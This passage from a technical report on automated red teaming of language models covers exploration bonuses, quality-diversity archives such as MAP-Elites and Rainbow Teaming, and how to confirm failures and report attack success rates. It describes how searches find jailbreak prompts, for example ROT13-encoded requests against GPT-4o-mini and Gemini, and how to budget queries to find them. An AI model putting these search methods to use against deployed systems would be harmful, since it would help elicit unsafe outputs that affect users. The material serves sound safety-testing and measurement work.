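An ensemble is a group of predictors that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. The bonus is the variance of their forecasts. On an unfamiliar prompt, five predictors may forecast five different failure rates. On a coin-flip prompt that the search has sent hundreds of times, all five should forecast about 50%, so the bonus disappears even though each verdict is still unpredictable.

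The predictors need enough data before their forecasts converge. If each one estimates a prompt's failure rate from its own n responses, the variance of their forecasts is about p(1 − p)/n. After ten responses, that is 0.025 for the coin-flip prompt and 0.002 for the prompt that fails 2% of the time. The bonus is therefore still about 13 times larger for the coin-flip prompt, but now it shrinks as the prompt is repeated.

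An ensemble can fail in two opposite ways. Its predictors may keep disagreeing about noise if every random observation is new, which is how Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain why ensembles resisted the television in their grid of rooms but not in Super Mario Bros. The predictors may also agree too soon, which Jarrett and colleagues say is common with large networks. The search would then miss prompts for which every predictor makes the same error.

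Information gain corrects the ensemble's bias toward erratic prompts. For a yes-or-no verdict, the tester averages the predictors' forecasts, calculates the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If every predictor gives a 50% chance of failure, both entropies are 0.69 nats and the gain is zero. If half give 100% and half give 0%, the first entropy is still 0.69 nats but the second is zero. The gain is then 0.69 nats, because one response would show which half is right.

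When the predictors nearly agree, the information gain is roughly their variance divided by twice the noise in the verdict, or 2p(1 − p). Substituting p(1 − p)/n for the variance leaves 1/(2n), which is the same for both prompts. If each prompt has its own record, information gain is therefore almost the same as a count-based bonus on the prompt. A predictor adds information beyond the count when it generalises, for instance by learning from fifty questions about refunds that the next one will probably behave the same way.

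The calculation needs a realistic range of predictions. If the ensemble's members are overconfident, the estimated gain will be too low. More exact methods keep a probability distribution over all possible models, but Hou and colleagues say these methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, extended this idea to a sequence of actions. An ordinary ensemble would reward every step that leads to the same uncertain corridor, although one visit might answer the question. Their bonus, conditional information gain, is

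log(disagreement + noise − overlap)

where the overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same planned sequence already cover.

Suppose a tester is choosing a batch of prompts, each with a disagreement of 1.0, and the noise is 0.1. The first prompt scores log(1.1), or 0.10. A second prompt about an unrelated question also scores 0.10. If the second prompt instead involves exactly the same uncertainty as the first, the overlap is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and its score falls to log(1.1 − 0.91), or about −1.7. A prompt on which the predictors fully agree would score log(0.1), or −2.3.

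Joseph and colleagues tested conditional information gain on twelve tasks, with five runs each. On grid tasks with a noisy television, methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded, while conditional information gain and an older ensemble method, Plan2Explore, kept succeeding throughout training. Without the television, conditional information gain had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore on one task. On another, a method that rewarded a wide spread of states had about twice as many successes as conditional information gain.

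The method needs a working ensemble and a noise estimate calculated from the ensemble's errors on its training data. This estimate is a single number for all situations, so it doesn't distinguish erratic prompts from stable ones. That would be a serious weakness on targets like Larsen's, whose instability depended heavily on the topic. A tester could use the separate noise figures from the repeat test in the overlap calculation.

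### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but can work out afterwards that the die showed some other number. If that explains the loss, the person already understands the game and would learn nothing from another bet.

Curiosity in Hindsight trains three networks to apply this test. A generator takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a code that represents the random part of the outcome. A reconstructor is trained to rebuild the outcome from the situation, the action and the code. A critic is trained to match each code with the situation and action it came from.

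The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when the critic succeeds. Without the critic, the generator could copy the whole outcome into the code, and the reconstructor would never make an error. The critic forces the code to contain only information that is independent of the situation and the action. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus falls to zero when all the networks are optimal, if they can represent the environment correctly.

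They added this method to BYOL-Explore, an existing form of curiosity based on prediction error, and tested both versions in their maze. When obstacles moved at random, the original agent rarely got past the second of four markers. When standing still produced random pixels, it stood still indefinitely. The new version explored the whole maze in both cases, although it adapted slightly more slowly when the pixels appeared on their own.

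The results in Montezuma's Revenge were similar. With "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move, the new version found most of the rooms, while the original found few. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. These experiments used three runs each. In a comparison on ten games, the new version usually did better, but each result came from a single run.

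For a chatbot's full responses, the reconstructor would have to learn every answer the target might give to a prompt and which code leads to each. Nobody has shown that this works for text. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the code could be a random number between 0 and 1, and the reconstructor would need to learn only the threshold below which the prompt fails. That threshold is the failure rate, which the tester can estimate without the three networks by repeating the prompt.

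### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy, rewarding improvement in prediction, was hard to put into practice. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

Hou and colleagues use two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and real observations. An error model learns to predict the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would make in the same situation. The bonus is this predicted error minus the current model's actual error. If a typical squared error falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the bonus is log(0.30/0.27), or about 0.11.

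The search receives no bonus until it has recorded enough errors to train the error model. After that, it receives a bonus only if the dynamics model improves measurably between updates. If the model doesn't improve, the bonus is zero, whether because the outcome is random, the model already predicts it accurately, or the model is too weak to learn it.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and the two reach zero together. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof gives only a lower limit on the bonus, so a less informative observation could still earn a larger bonus.

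The simplest experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, the learning-progress bonus reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and gave unequal bonuses along the way, which would have drawn an agent to the random pairs for a while. EDT, a similarity-based bonus, stayed higher for the random pairs. No agent chose what to look at, so the test didn't measure how the bonuses affect exploration.

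The maze experiment measured exploration by how many states an agent reached, out of 2,176 across three rooms, averaged over ten runs. Learning progress reached the most states with noise, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with noise the agent could trigger. Without noise, EDT reached the most, 1,276.

According to the paper's text, learning progress came first in every version of the maze, with an average of 1,347.6 states. But if that is a plain average of the three versions, its result without noise was about 1,269, just behind EDT. The text also gives it an average lead of 95 states over the next-best method, but its result was about 165 states higher with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason for noise to help, so chance differences between runs may be larger than the lead.

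They also tested seven methods on MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Method | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) | Relative loss (%) |
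|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.50 ± 9.08 | 67.04 ± 14.60 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.22 ± 2.04 | 61.02 ± 5.03 | 33.1 |
| EDT (similarity-based) | 82.16 ± 13.57 | 53.52 ± 10.53 | 34.9 |
| Random network distillation | 45.50 ± 14.53 | 28.00 ± 10.10 | 38.5 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.00 ± 12.31 | 13.20 ± 4.62 | 60.0 |
| EME (similarity-based) | 89.16 ± 3.40 | 32.46 ± 11.31 | 63.6 |
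| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.92 ± 5.13 | 12.80 ± 3.19 | 85.9 |

Learning progress lost the smallest share of its coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than four of the other methods. With noise, its coverage was 6 percentage points higher than that of ensemble disagreement. Each figure comes from five runs, and if the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The experiment therefore does not show that learning progress explores better than an ensemble under noise. The evidence that both do better than inverse-dynamics curiosity is much stronger.

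The losses reflect more than distraction. An agent that set the extra control at random, without seeking out the noise, might still freeze the car about half the time. It would then visit fewer bins because it had fewer useful moves.

In tests on three Atari games, each with and without noise, learning progress had the highest score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but lost all of that score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress began to score well within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million.

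### What carries over to language models

These results depend heavily on the test. For example, the television barely affected noise subtraction in its inventors' grid of rooms, but the method lost 60% of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar. Mavor-Parker, Jarrett, Hou and Joseph each led a team that designed one of the methods, and in each paper the team's own method was the best or among the best under noise. None of the four teams tested a language model. Ensemble disagreement has the most encouraging record in other teams' experiments. It did well in Hou and colleagues' tests, and Plan2Explore, which uses it, resisted the television in Joseph and colleagues' grid.

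Testers can replace some of these methods by sending the same prompt more than once. The table below gives estimates for a search that would otherwise send 10,000 prompts once each and predict the judge's verdict.

| Method | What it needs first | Extra queries | Likely use in red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting measured noise | A forecast made before the responses arrive | 10,000 for two responses per prompt, or 90,000 for ten | Good for common failures, poor for rare ones |
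| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictors that have seen enough verdicts to agree on familiar prompts | None | Good for choosing which prompts to send |
| Information gain | An ensemble whose disagreement reflects its real uncertainty | None | Good, with less preference for erratic prompts |
| Conditional information gain | The same ensemble and an estimate of the noise | About 400 for a repeat test | Good for choosing a varied batch |
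| Curiosity in hindsight | Three trained networks | None for repeats, but probably many responses for training | Poor, because repeats give the failure rate directly |
| Learning progress | A measurable improvement between updates | About 340 for each comparison in the example below | Possible for groups of prompts, poor for single prompts |

Measuring learning progress takes many responses because small improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a prompt fails 30% of the time, and training moves the predictor's forecast from 40% to the correct 30%. Its expected squared error falls only from 0.22 to 0.21. Even if the tester saves the old predictor and scores both versions on the same fresh responses, it takes about 340 responses to make the improvement twice its standard error. Those responses would already estimate the failure rate to within about 5 percentage points, so the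 tester would no longer need a bonus for that prompt. It makes more sense to measure learning progress across many prompts that use the same strategy.

The approach that uses the fewest queries combines an ensemble with a small number of repeats. The tester sends perhaps 2,000 varied prompts once each and trains five small classifiers to predict the verdict from the prompt's embedding. For each later batch, the attacker writes ten times as many prompts as the query budget allows. Without querying the target, the classifiers score all of these prompts by information gain, with a discount for overlap, and the tester sends only the highest-scoring tenth.

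The tester then sends each chosen prompt twice and uses the product formula to check whether the classifiers' forecasts were wrong. If the ensemble gives high scores to a group of prompts but the products average close to zero, the forecasts for that group were already about right. The classifiers may be disagreeing about noise, or about differences too small to matter.

Another check is to send one erratic prompt 50 times, retrain the classifiers on the results and recalculate the prompt's bonus. By then the expected information from another response has fallen from 0.19 nats to about 0.01, so if the bonus has barely changed, it is still rewarding noise.

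## Maintaining an archive when every result is a random draw

A search also needs a rule for which findings to keep in its archive, and many searches then pick prompts from the archive to alter next. If a chance response puts a weak prompt there, these searches can go on to generate new prompts from it.

### One best prompt per cell

Most grid-based red teaming follows MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. It divides the possible descriptors into a grid of cells. For a chatbot, one axis might be the style of attack and the other the kind of harm. The search picks a stored prompt at random, alters it, sends it to the target, and computes the new prompt's score and descriptor. If the matching cell is empty, the search stores the new prompt there. Otherwise, the new prompt replaces the current occupant, called the elite, only if it scores higher.

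The grid keeps a mediocre finding that is the only one of its kind, and such a finding may become a useful starting point. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rainbow Teaming*, which adapts MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Their search had a lower success rate when it ignored its stored prompts, and also when it could alter prompts only within their own cells.

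MAP-Elites assumes that one test gives a prompt's true score and its true cell. When the target is random, either can be wrong.

### Lucky scores

With a pass-or-fail judge, one lucky response can keep a weak prompt in a cell permanently. Suppose a prompt causes a failure 5% of the time and happens to cause one when the search tries it, earning the maximum score of 1. A later prompt that causes a failure 95% of the time can only tie that score, so the weaker prompt stays.

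A finer scale helps less than one might expect. On the 0-to-4 severity scale used earlier, repeated scores for one prompt had a variance of 0.30. If a search tries 200 near-copies of a prompt whose true average is 2.0, and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best will score about 3.5. A new prompt with a true average of 2.5 would beat that score on a single try only about 3% of the time. Most prompts that do enter the archive get there through even luckier scores, so the recorded scores keep rising while the true averages barely change.

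### Findings in the wrong cell

Random descriptors cause a different error. Suppose a search produces 200 near-copies of one prompt. Each copy lands in its true cell 90% of the time and otherwise in one of 20 initially empty cells, chosen at random. Each copy therefore has a 0.5% chance of landing in any given wrong cell, and that cell stays empty after all 200 copies with probability 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. On average, the copies fill about 13 of the 20 wrong cells, so the archive records about 14 kinds of behaviour when there is only one.

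This error compounds because MAP-Elites chooses the next prompt to alter from the filled cells. If the archive also holds 20 real findings, copies of the noisy prompt make up 14 of its 34 entries. The search will spend 41% of its effort on them, instead of the 5% it would spend if the prompt filled only one cell.

Running each stored prompt five more times and taking a majority vote removes almost all of the false entries. At least three of the five runs will land in the true cell 99.1% of the time, so the vote would leave about 0.1 false cells on average. The vote excludes the original response because any false entry came from that response. Re-running the 14 stored prompts takes 70 queries, compared with 1,000 for running all 200 copies five times.

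The tester can run the check whenever a prompt is about to enter an empty cell, instead of cleaning up once at the end, after the search has already wasted effort. About 20 of the 200 copies would land in a wrong cell and trigger the check, which adds about 100 queries.

A misplaced finding can also push out a real one. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a search for different ways a robot can walk. A faulty sensor reading makes a four-legged gait look three-legged, so the search stores it in the cell for three-legged gaits. True three-legged gaits are slower, so none can replace it, and the final collection has no three-legged gait.

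### What happened on simulated robots

The most thorough test of these problems comes from robotics. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) studied searches for a collection of good, varied solutions when each solution's score and descriptor are random draws. Each solution was a controller for a simulated robot, and each archive had 1,024 cells.

They used four tasks. In two of them, with a jointed arm and a six-legged robot, they added the same amount of random noise to every measured score and descriptor. In the other two, with a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called the Ant (the hardest task), the robot started each trial in a slightly different random position. Some controllers can correct for a bad start and others fall over, so the amount of noise in the results depended on the controller.

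The comparison covered seven methods at up to four budgets, with ten runs of each combination, for 1,120 runs in total. The budget counted every evaluation, including repeats, so that a method that repeats its tests would not look better simply because it ran more of them. A method with 1,024 evaluations per round could test 1,024 new controllers once each or 128 new controllers eight times each.

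To find out what each archive really contained, they re-ran every stored controller 512 times. They then sorted the controllers into a new grid by median score and median descriptor, and called this grid the corrected archive. They tried between 16 and 16,384 runs and chose 512 because the error stopped shrinking noticeably beyond that. These runs were only for measurement, so the search could not use them.

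An archive's QD-Score is the sum of all the scores in it. The loss is the fraction of that sum that disappears in the corrected archive, so an archive whose QD-Score drops from 100 to 60 after correction has a loss of 0.4. A reproducibility score measures how consistently each controller lands in the same place. Each cell contributes 1 minus the ratio of its descriptor variance to the largest variance seen in that cell, and the score is the sum of these contributions.

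Plain MAP-Elites had the largest loss. A version that tried random controllers and never improved on any of them had a smaller loss on three of the four tasks, and on the walker it also had the better corrected archive. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps altering the controllers it has stored, so it tests many similar ones until one scores well by luck. A red-teaming search that keeps rewording a successful prompt similarly tests many close variants until one succeeds by luck.

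The obvious remedy, testing every new solution several times and storing the average, did worse than plain MAP-Elites at the smallest budget and no better on the six-legged robot and the Ant. Its archives on those two tasks were also smaller. The likely reason is that early controllers are unreliable, and a search that accepts only reliable ones discards the starting points for better ones.

On the Ant, two methods that store new controllers readily and keep re-testing the stored ones beat every other method, provided the budget was large enough to re-test the whole archive each round.

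Testing every newcomer repeatedly is easier to defend than never repeating a test. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) also used an Ant task, and gave each method about 430 million evaluations. Testing each newcomer 32 times led to a corrected QD-Score of 307, compared with 118 for plain MAP-Elites. With that many evaluations, a search can perhaps reject many promising but unreliable controllers and still do well. Few testers of language models will be able to run so many.

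### Ways to re-test an archive

In adaptive sampling, a method from 2019, a newcomer can replace an elite only after it has been tested as many times as the elite. The search drops the newcomer early if it looks unpromising. Each challenge also triggers one more test of the elite, so the prompts that survive longest have been tested the most. If an elite turns out to belong in another cell, it moves there, and a reserve from its old cell replaces it.

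Archive sampling is simpler. In every round, the search empties the archive, tests each stored solution once more, and puts it back according to its updated average. A solution that was stored because of a lucky result soon loses its place, but a new solution with one good result can still displace one that has done well for fifty rounds. Parallel adaptive sampling, the other method that did well on the Ant, reduces this problem by testing new solutions about as often as the typical stored solution.

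Deep-Grid tests each solution only once. It keeps many solutions in each cell and lets any new solution replace any of them, whatever their scores. A solution that reliably lands in one cell gradually fills it with near-copies, and testing these works much like testing one solution repeatedly. Deep-Grid did best on every task except the Ant.

That reasoning fails when the solutions in a cell are not alike. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) tested walking robots whose controllers had about 20,000 parameters each. Deep-Grid's losses were close to those of plain MAP-Elites, while testing each new controller ten times reduced the loss on all four tasks. Prompts probably resemble these controllers, because two role-play attacks about fraud can share a cell and have almost nothing else in common, which makes one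 poor evidence about the other.

Extract-ME, which Flageat, Huber and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a fixed quarter of each round's evaluations to re-test stored solutions. In a round of 128 evaluations, it tests 96 new solutions and takes up to 32 stored ones out of the archive to test again. It keeps every past result and up to eight candidates per cell, and it re-tests the top candidates most often. On standard benchmarks, it matched or beat the best existing method for each task.

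Grillotti and colleagues call an archive built from single tests "illusory". Their method, ARIA, repairs an archive after the search has finished. For each stored solution, ARIA finds the cell it lands in on average, then adjusts the solution to land there more reliably. When comparing two versions of a solution, it ranks any result inside the cell above any result outside it, and uses the score only to rank results inside. It then uses the repaired solutions to fill neighbouring empty cells.

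Across three tasks, ARIA increased the number of cells filled in the corrected archive by at least half. On the Ant task, it raised the corrected QD-Score to 766, but it used about 410,000 evaluations per cell, 27 times as many as Munshi and colleagues had for their whole search of a language model. It also works by making small changes to thousands of numerical parameters, which a prompt doesn't have.

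The table below estimates what each method would require in red teaming. It assumes that the archive starts with 300 prompts, that the search tries 1,000 new ones in ten batches, and that every new prompt falls in an occupied cell.

| Method | Queries | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAP-Elites | 1,000 | Cheapest, and explores freely | Keeps lucky and misplaced findings |
| Five tests for every newcomer | 5,000 | Simple, and all tests can run at once | Spends most queries on poor prompts and may reject useful starting points |
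| Adaptive sampling, with ten tests per stored prompt | 2,000 to 11,000 | Compares prompts on equal evidence | Tests have to run one after another |
| Archive sampling | 4,000 | Did well on the hardest robot task | Cost grows with the archive |
| Deep-Grid | 1,000 | Needs no repeat tests | Assumes that prompts in one cell behave alike |
| Extract-ME | About 1,330 | Fixed cost for an archive of any size | A newcomer's single result can still beat a long record |
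| ARIA | About 410,000 per cell | Largest improvement on robots | Unaffordable, and has no direct equivalent for text |

### What red-teaming archives do

*Rainbow Teaming* avoids misplaced findings by choosing the cell first. The search picks a style of attack and a kind of harm, and a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit them. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which describes a later system, summarises the method as using one language model as the target, one to alter prompts and one as the judge. The target's response does not affect where a prompt goes, but a prompt may not suit its cell if the model that wrote it ignored part of the instruction.

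The judge compares the response to the new prompt with the response to the stored one, and the prompt with the more harmful response takes the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues take a majority vote over several judgements and swap the order of the two responses. This reduces noise in the judge, but every vote concerns the same pair of responses. The target answers a new prompt only once before the comparison, so a prompt can still win the cell because of one unusually harmful response. If the search also reuses that response in later comparisons, the prompt will be harder to replace for the rest of the run.

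After 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses. If this figure counts the same responses that got the prompts into the archive, the rate would be lower with fresh responses. In a separate test on 100 specific harmful requests, the team generated four new responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. That is a reasonable model of a user who keeps trying, but a prompt that draws a harmful response 20% of the time would pass this test 59% of the time.

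The 2026 systems are more exposed to lucky results. Munshi and colleagues send each prompt about once and never re-test what they have stored. They report that the search filled 63% of the grid for Llama-3-8B and found 370 "distinct vulnerability niches", which is 94% of the filled cells. But the search made 15,000 queries to fill 394 cells, an average of about 38 per cell, and each cell kept only the highest score. If every prompt had the same 7% chance of a harmful response, the highest-scoring of 38 responses would be harmful 94% of the time.

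For GPT-OSS-20B, where the search filled fewer cells, a 1.5% chance would be enough to produce the reported 64%. These calculations assume that queries are spread evenly and that all prompts are equally effective, which is certainly too simple. Llama-3-8B may well be as vulnerable as the map suggests, but the map would look much the same if the model were less vulnerable.

Noise in the descriptors may also have inflated the number of niches. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 for indirectness and for claimed authority, and each cell is 0.04 wide on both scales. If repeated ratings of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.04, a prompt at the centre of its cell would return to that cell only 15% of the time. The tester can measure this noise by rating one prompt 20 times, without sending anything to the target.

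Munshi and colleagues also compared the map with and without defences. When a filter screened out unusual text, 76.5% of the harmful cells remained harmful, and when another model paraphrased the prompts, 70.0% did. They conclude that the defences shrink the vulnerable region without removing it. The comparison needs a second run with no defence. If only 80% of the cells stayed harmful in that run, the text filter would have done almost nothing. In their wider comparison, some models varied greatly between runs. Over three runs, Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 harmful cells with a standard deviation of 77, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95 with a standard deviation of 1.7.

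*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* also queries the target only once per prompt. It reports that models have different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to hypothetical scenarios written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was vulnerable to direct requests in the same code.

Chance could produce such a contrast. The search ran for 30 generations of 30 prompts and filled 36 cells, so each filled cell had about 25 tries. If two models both complied 3% of the time, each would have a 53% chance of showing at least one success in a given cell. Only one of the two models would look vulnerable in about half of the cells.

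The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is easier to trust. No cell contained a response that the judge counted as compliance. Keeping the best of many tries can make a model look more vulnerable than it is, but it can't cause a success to be missed. The remaining doubt is that the judge sometimes mistook an ambiguous answer for a refusal.

Replacing the grid does not remove the problem. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group prompts with similar text into "species" and choose which prompts to alter from those groups. In one of their two methods, the highest-scoring prompt becomes the centre of its group. Prompts too far from the new centre are dropped from the group and can no longer be altered. A lucky response can therefore shift a whole group. When the same prompt appeared more than once in the data used to set up the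 method, they kept its highest score. They list repeated sampling of responses as future work.

Having more groups of prompts, or species, did not mean higher scores. Over ten runs, the version that ended with a median of 89 species had a median score of 0.69 for its 50 best prompts, while a version with two species reached 0.80. Many of the highest-scoring prompts in the two-species version were rewordings of a few starting prompts, and about half came from one request about attacking databases.

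An archive of single tests works well when the result is repeatable. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) search for ways to fool models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. A finding counts only if an exact check shows that an edit made a correct answer wrong and the grading model still raised its score. The grading model outputs a probability without sampling text, so a second run should give almost the same score. Shihab and Afrin count visited cells separately from cells where the search found a failure. After retraining the model on the failures, they attack it again from scratch, because fixing one example does not show that its cell is safe.

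### Re-testing prompts in practice

The evidence for re-testing stored findings comes from simulated robots. It applies to language models only by analogy, and none of the red-teaming experiments above compares an archive that re-tests its prompts with one that does not. Both errors follow from the replacement rule, though, so they should occur wherever scores or descriptors are random. The best remedy is less certain, because queries to a large model cost much more than robot simulations.

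Extract-ME's division of effort seems the most practical to copy. With 15,000 queries, a search could use a quarter of them (3,750) for re-tests and the other 11,250 to try new prompts. This would allow about 10 re-tests per filled cell for an archive the size of the Llama-3-8B map, and about 17 for one the size of the GPT-OSS-20B map. Some re-tests would go to prompts that are later replaced, so the prompts in the final archive would have fewer.

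For each prompt, the archive should store the number of responses, the number of failures and the cells in which the responses landed, instead of the best score, so that re-tests can correct the entry.

The tester also needs a rule for newcomers, since one failure in one try looks better than seven in ten. Adaptive sampling's rule works well with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the elite has failed in seven of ten responses, a newcomer must fail in at least eight of ten to replace it, so the search can drop the newcomer after its third safe response. A newcomer that fails 10% of the time would then use about 3.3 queries on average instead of ten. Newcomers to an empty cell can enter after a shorter check, which keeps unreliable but useful starting points in the archive.

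In robotics, Flageat and Cully used the median of repeated scores. The median of pass-or-fail verdicts is zero for any prompt that fails less than half the time, so the average is a better choice here. Robotics researchers also average descriptors, but this doesn't work for categories such as "refund" and "voucher", which have no midpoint.

Robotics researchers also prefer solutions that behave the same way every time, since somebody may want to use them. Adaptive sampling discards a solution that lands outside its main cell too often. In red teaming, that rule, like AFL++'s, would discard a prompt that produces dangerous advice 2% of the time. The majority vote would move the prompt to the cell for harmless advice, hiding its one dangerous response.

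The tester should therefore use the grid only to choose which prompts the search alters next. A separate list can hold every response the judge flags, along with its prompt and the cell where it first appeared, even after the prompt loses its place in the grid. Each entry is a candidate failure, and becomes a confirmed one only after the tester has sampled fresh responses to the prompt and established how often the failure occurs.

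## Confirming a failure and estimating how often it occurs

Suppose a search sends 1,000 different prompts to a chatbot once each. Ten of them cause a failure 80% of the time, and the other 990 cause one 2% of the time. The search will find about 28 failures, about 8 from the ten strong prompts and 20 from the weak ones. Reading the 28 responses won't show which prompts cause failures often, because a failure from a weak prompt can look just as harmful as one from a strong prompt.

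The tester can separate the strong prompts from the weak ones by sending each of the 28 prompts five more times and keeping those that fail at least three times. A strong prompt passes this check 94% of the time, so about 7.5 of the 8 remain. A weak prompt passes about once in 13,000 checks. The check takes about 140 queries in total, or about 90 if the tester stops testing each prompt once it has three failures or three safe responses.

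Two of the ten strong prompts probably gave a safe response the first time, so they were never checked. Recovering them takes a lot of extra testing. Running the other 972 prompts again would find one or two of them, along with about 19 new lucky failures to check.

### Estimating on fresh responses

The five extra responses helped determine which prompts were kept, so they overstate how often those prompts fail. The table shows how large this bias can be and compares the check with a looser one.

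| True failure rate | Chance of at least 3 failures in 5 | Average rate those 5 responses show, for prompts that pass | Chance of at least 2 failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | 60% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 61% | 26% |
| 30% | 16% | 64% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | 83% | Almost 100% |

A prompt that causes a failure 30% of the time will usually not pass the stricter check, but if it does, its five responses will make its failure rate look twice as high as it is. The tester therefore needs a third set of responses to estimate the rate. Collecting 50 responses for each prompt that passes would take about 375 queries. If 40 of the 50 are failures, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count and so remains reliable for small samples and for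 rates near zero. The report should now list the finding as a confirmed failure, with the count, the interval, the target's settings and the judge.

The looser check keeps many more prompts of moderate strength. It uses about 280 queries and lets a weak prompt through in roughly one search out of three, which seems a good tradeoff when a third set of responses will follow anyway.

The right threshold depends on the target. If the weak prompts failed 20% of the time, the first pass would produce about 198 lucky failures, and about 11 of them would pass the three-in-five check, more than the eight strong prompts. Requiring seven failures in ten would remove nearly all of those 11 and still keep seven of the strong prompts.

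### When no failure appears

A prompt with failure rate p gives n safe responses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n safe responses the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Fifty safe responses give a limit of 6%, and 150 give a limit of 2%. Showing that a prompt fails less than once in a thousand responses takes about 3,000 safe responses in a row. The approximation is poor for very small n. The exact limit after five safe responses is 45%, so five safe responses are weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

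The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-ran 137 software tests that an earlier study had classed as flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. On new hardware, 100 re-runs reproduced the flakiness in only 49 of them. Sixty-one passed every time under both of the study's methods. The formula gives a limit of about 3% for each of those 61 tests. That limit may well be correct on the new machines and wrong on the old ones. Similarly, a limit measured on one version of a hosted model may not hold for the next.

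### What an attack success rate measures

A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 tries. Researchers report both the 1% and the 63% kind of figure as an attack success rate. In the example of 1,000 prompts, 2.8% of attempts fail. If the tester sends every prompt 100 times, 2.8% of attempts still fail, but 87% of prompts fail at least once. If the prompts pursue 20 harmful goals between them, practically every goal is achieved at least once. The target is the same in all three cases, so a success rate means little unless the report states whether it counts attempts, prompts or goals, and how many tries each one had.

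*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often published comparisons confuse the failure rate per response with the chance of at least one failure in many responses. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. It drew 392 responses to each request with its own method and judged the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, but drew only one response with the rival. At a failure rate of 1% per response, an attack given 392 tries succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

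They repeated part of that study on two Llama 2 models, using 100 harmful requests and collecting 49 responses to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of single responses were harmful at nearly every setting, and only the highest temperatures changed that rate much. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature.

The two results are consistent because temperature changed how the failures were spread among the requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do. The single-response rate is 20%, and the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries is also 20%. If each of the 100 requests instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

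Repetition alone can also rival elaborate attacks. In a comparison of 17 attack methods against Llama 2 7B, the best method had a success rate of 88% with about 50 tries per request, while the unaltered requests had a rate of 31% with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The requests also make the model look worse than it is, since some are for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any sensible rule. Even so, a tester who allows an attack 50 tries should give the unaltered request 50 tries too.

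Judge errors distort the rate as well. If α is the true failure rate, the judge reports on average

measured rate = (share of failures it catches) × α + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that both fail half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the targets. When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times too high. The error is larger still if a prompt counts as a failure when any one of many tries is flagged. With that judge, a target that never fails would appear to fail at least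 once in 100 tries on 63% of prompts. A person should therefore read the flagged responses whenever the measured rate is close to the judge's false alarm rate.

### Scoring each attack by its share of successes
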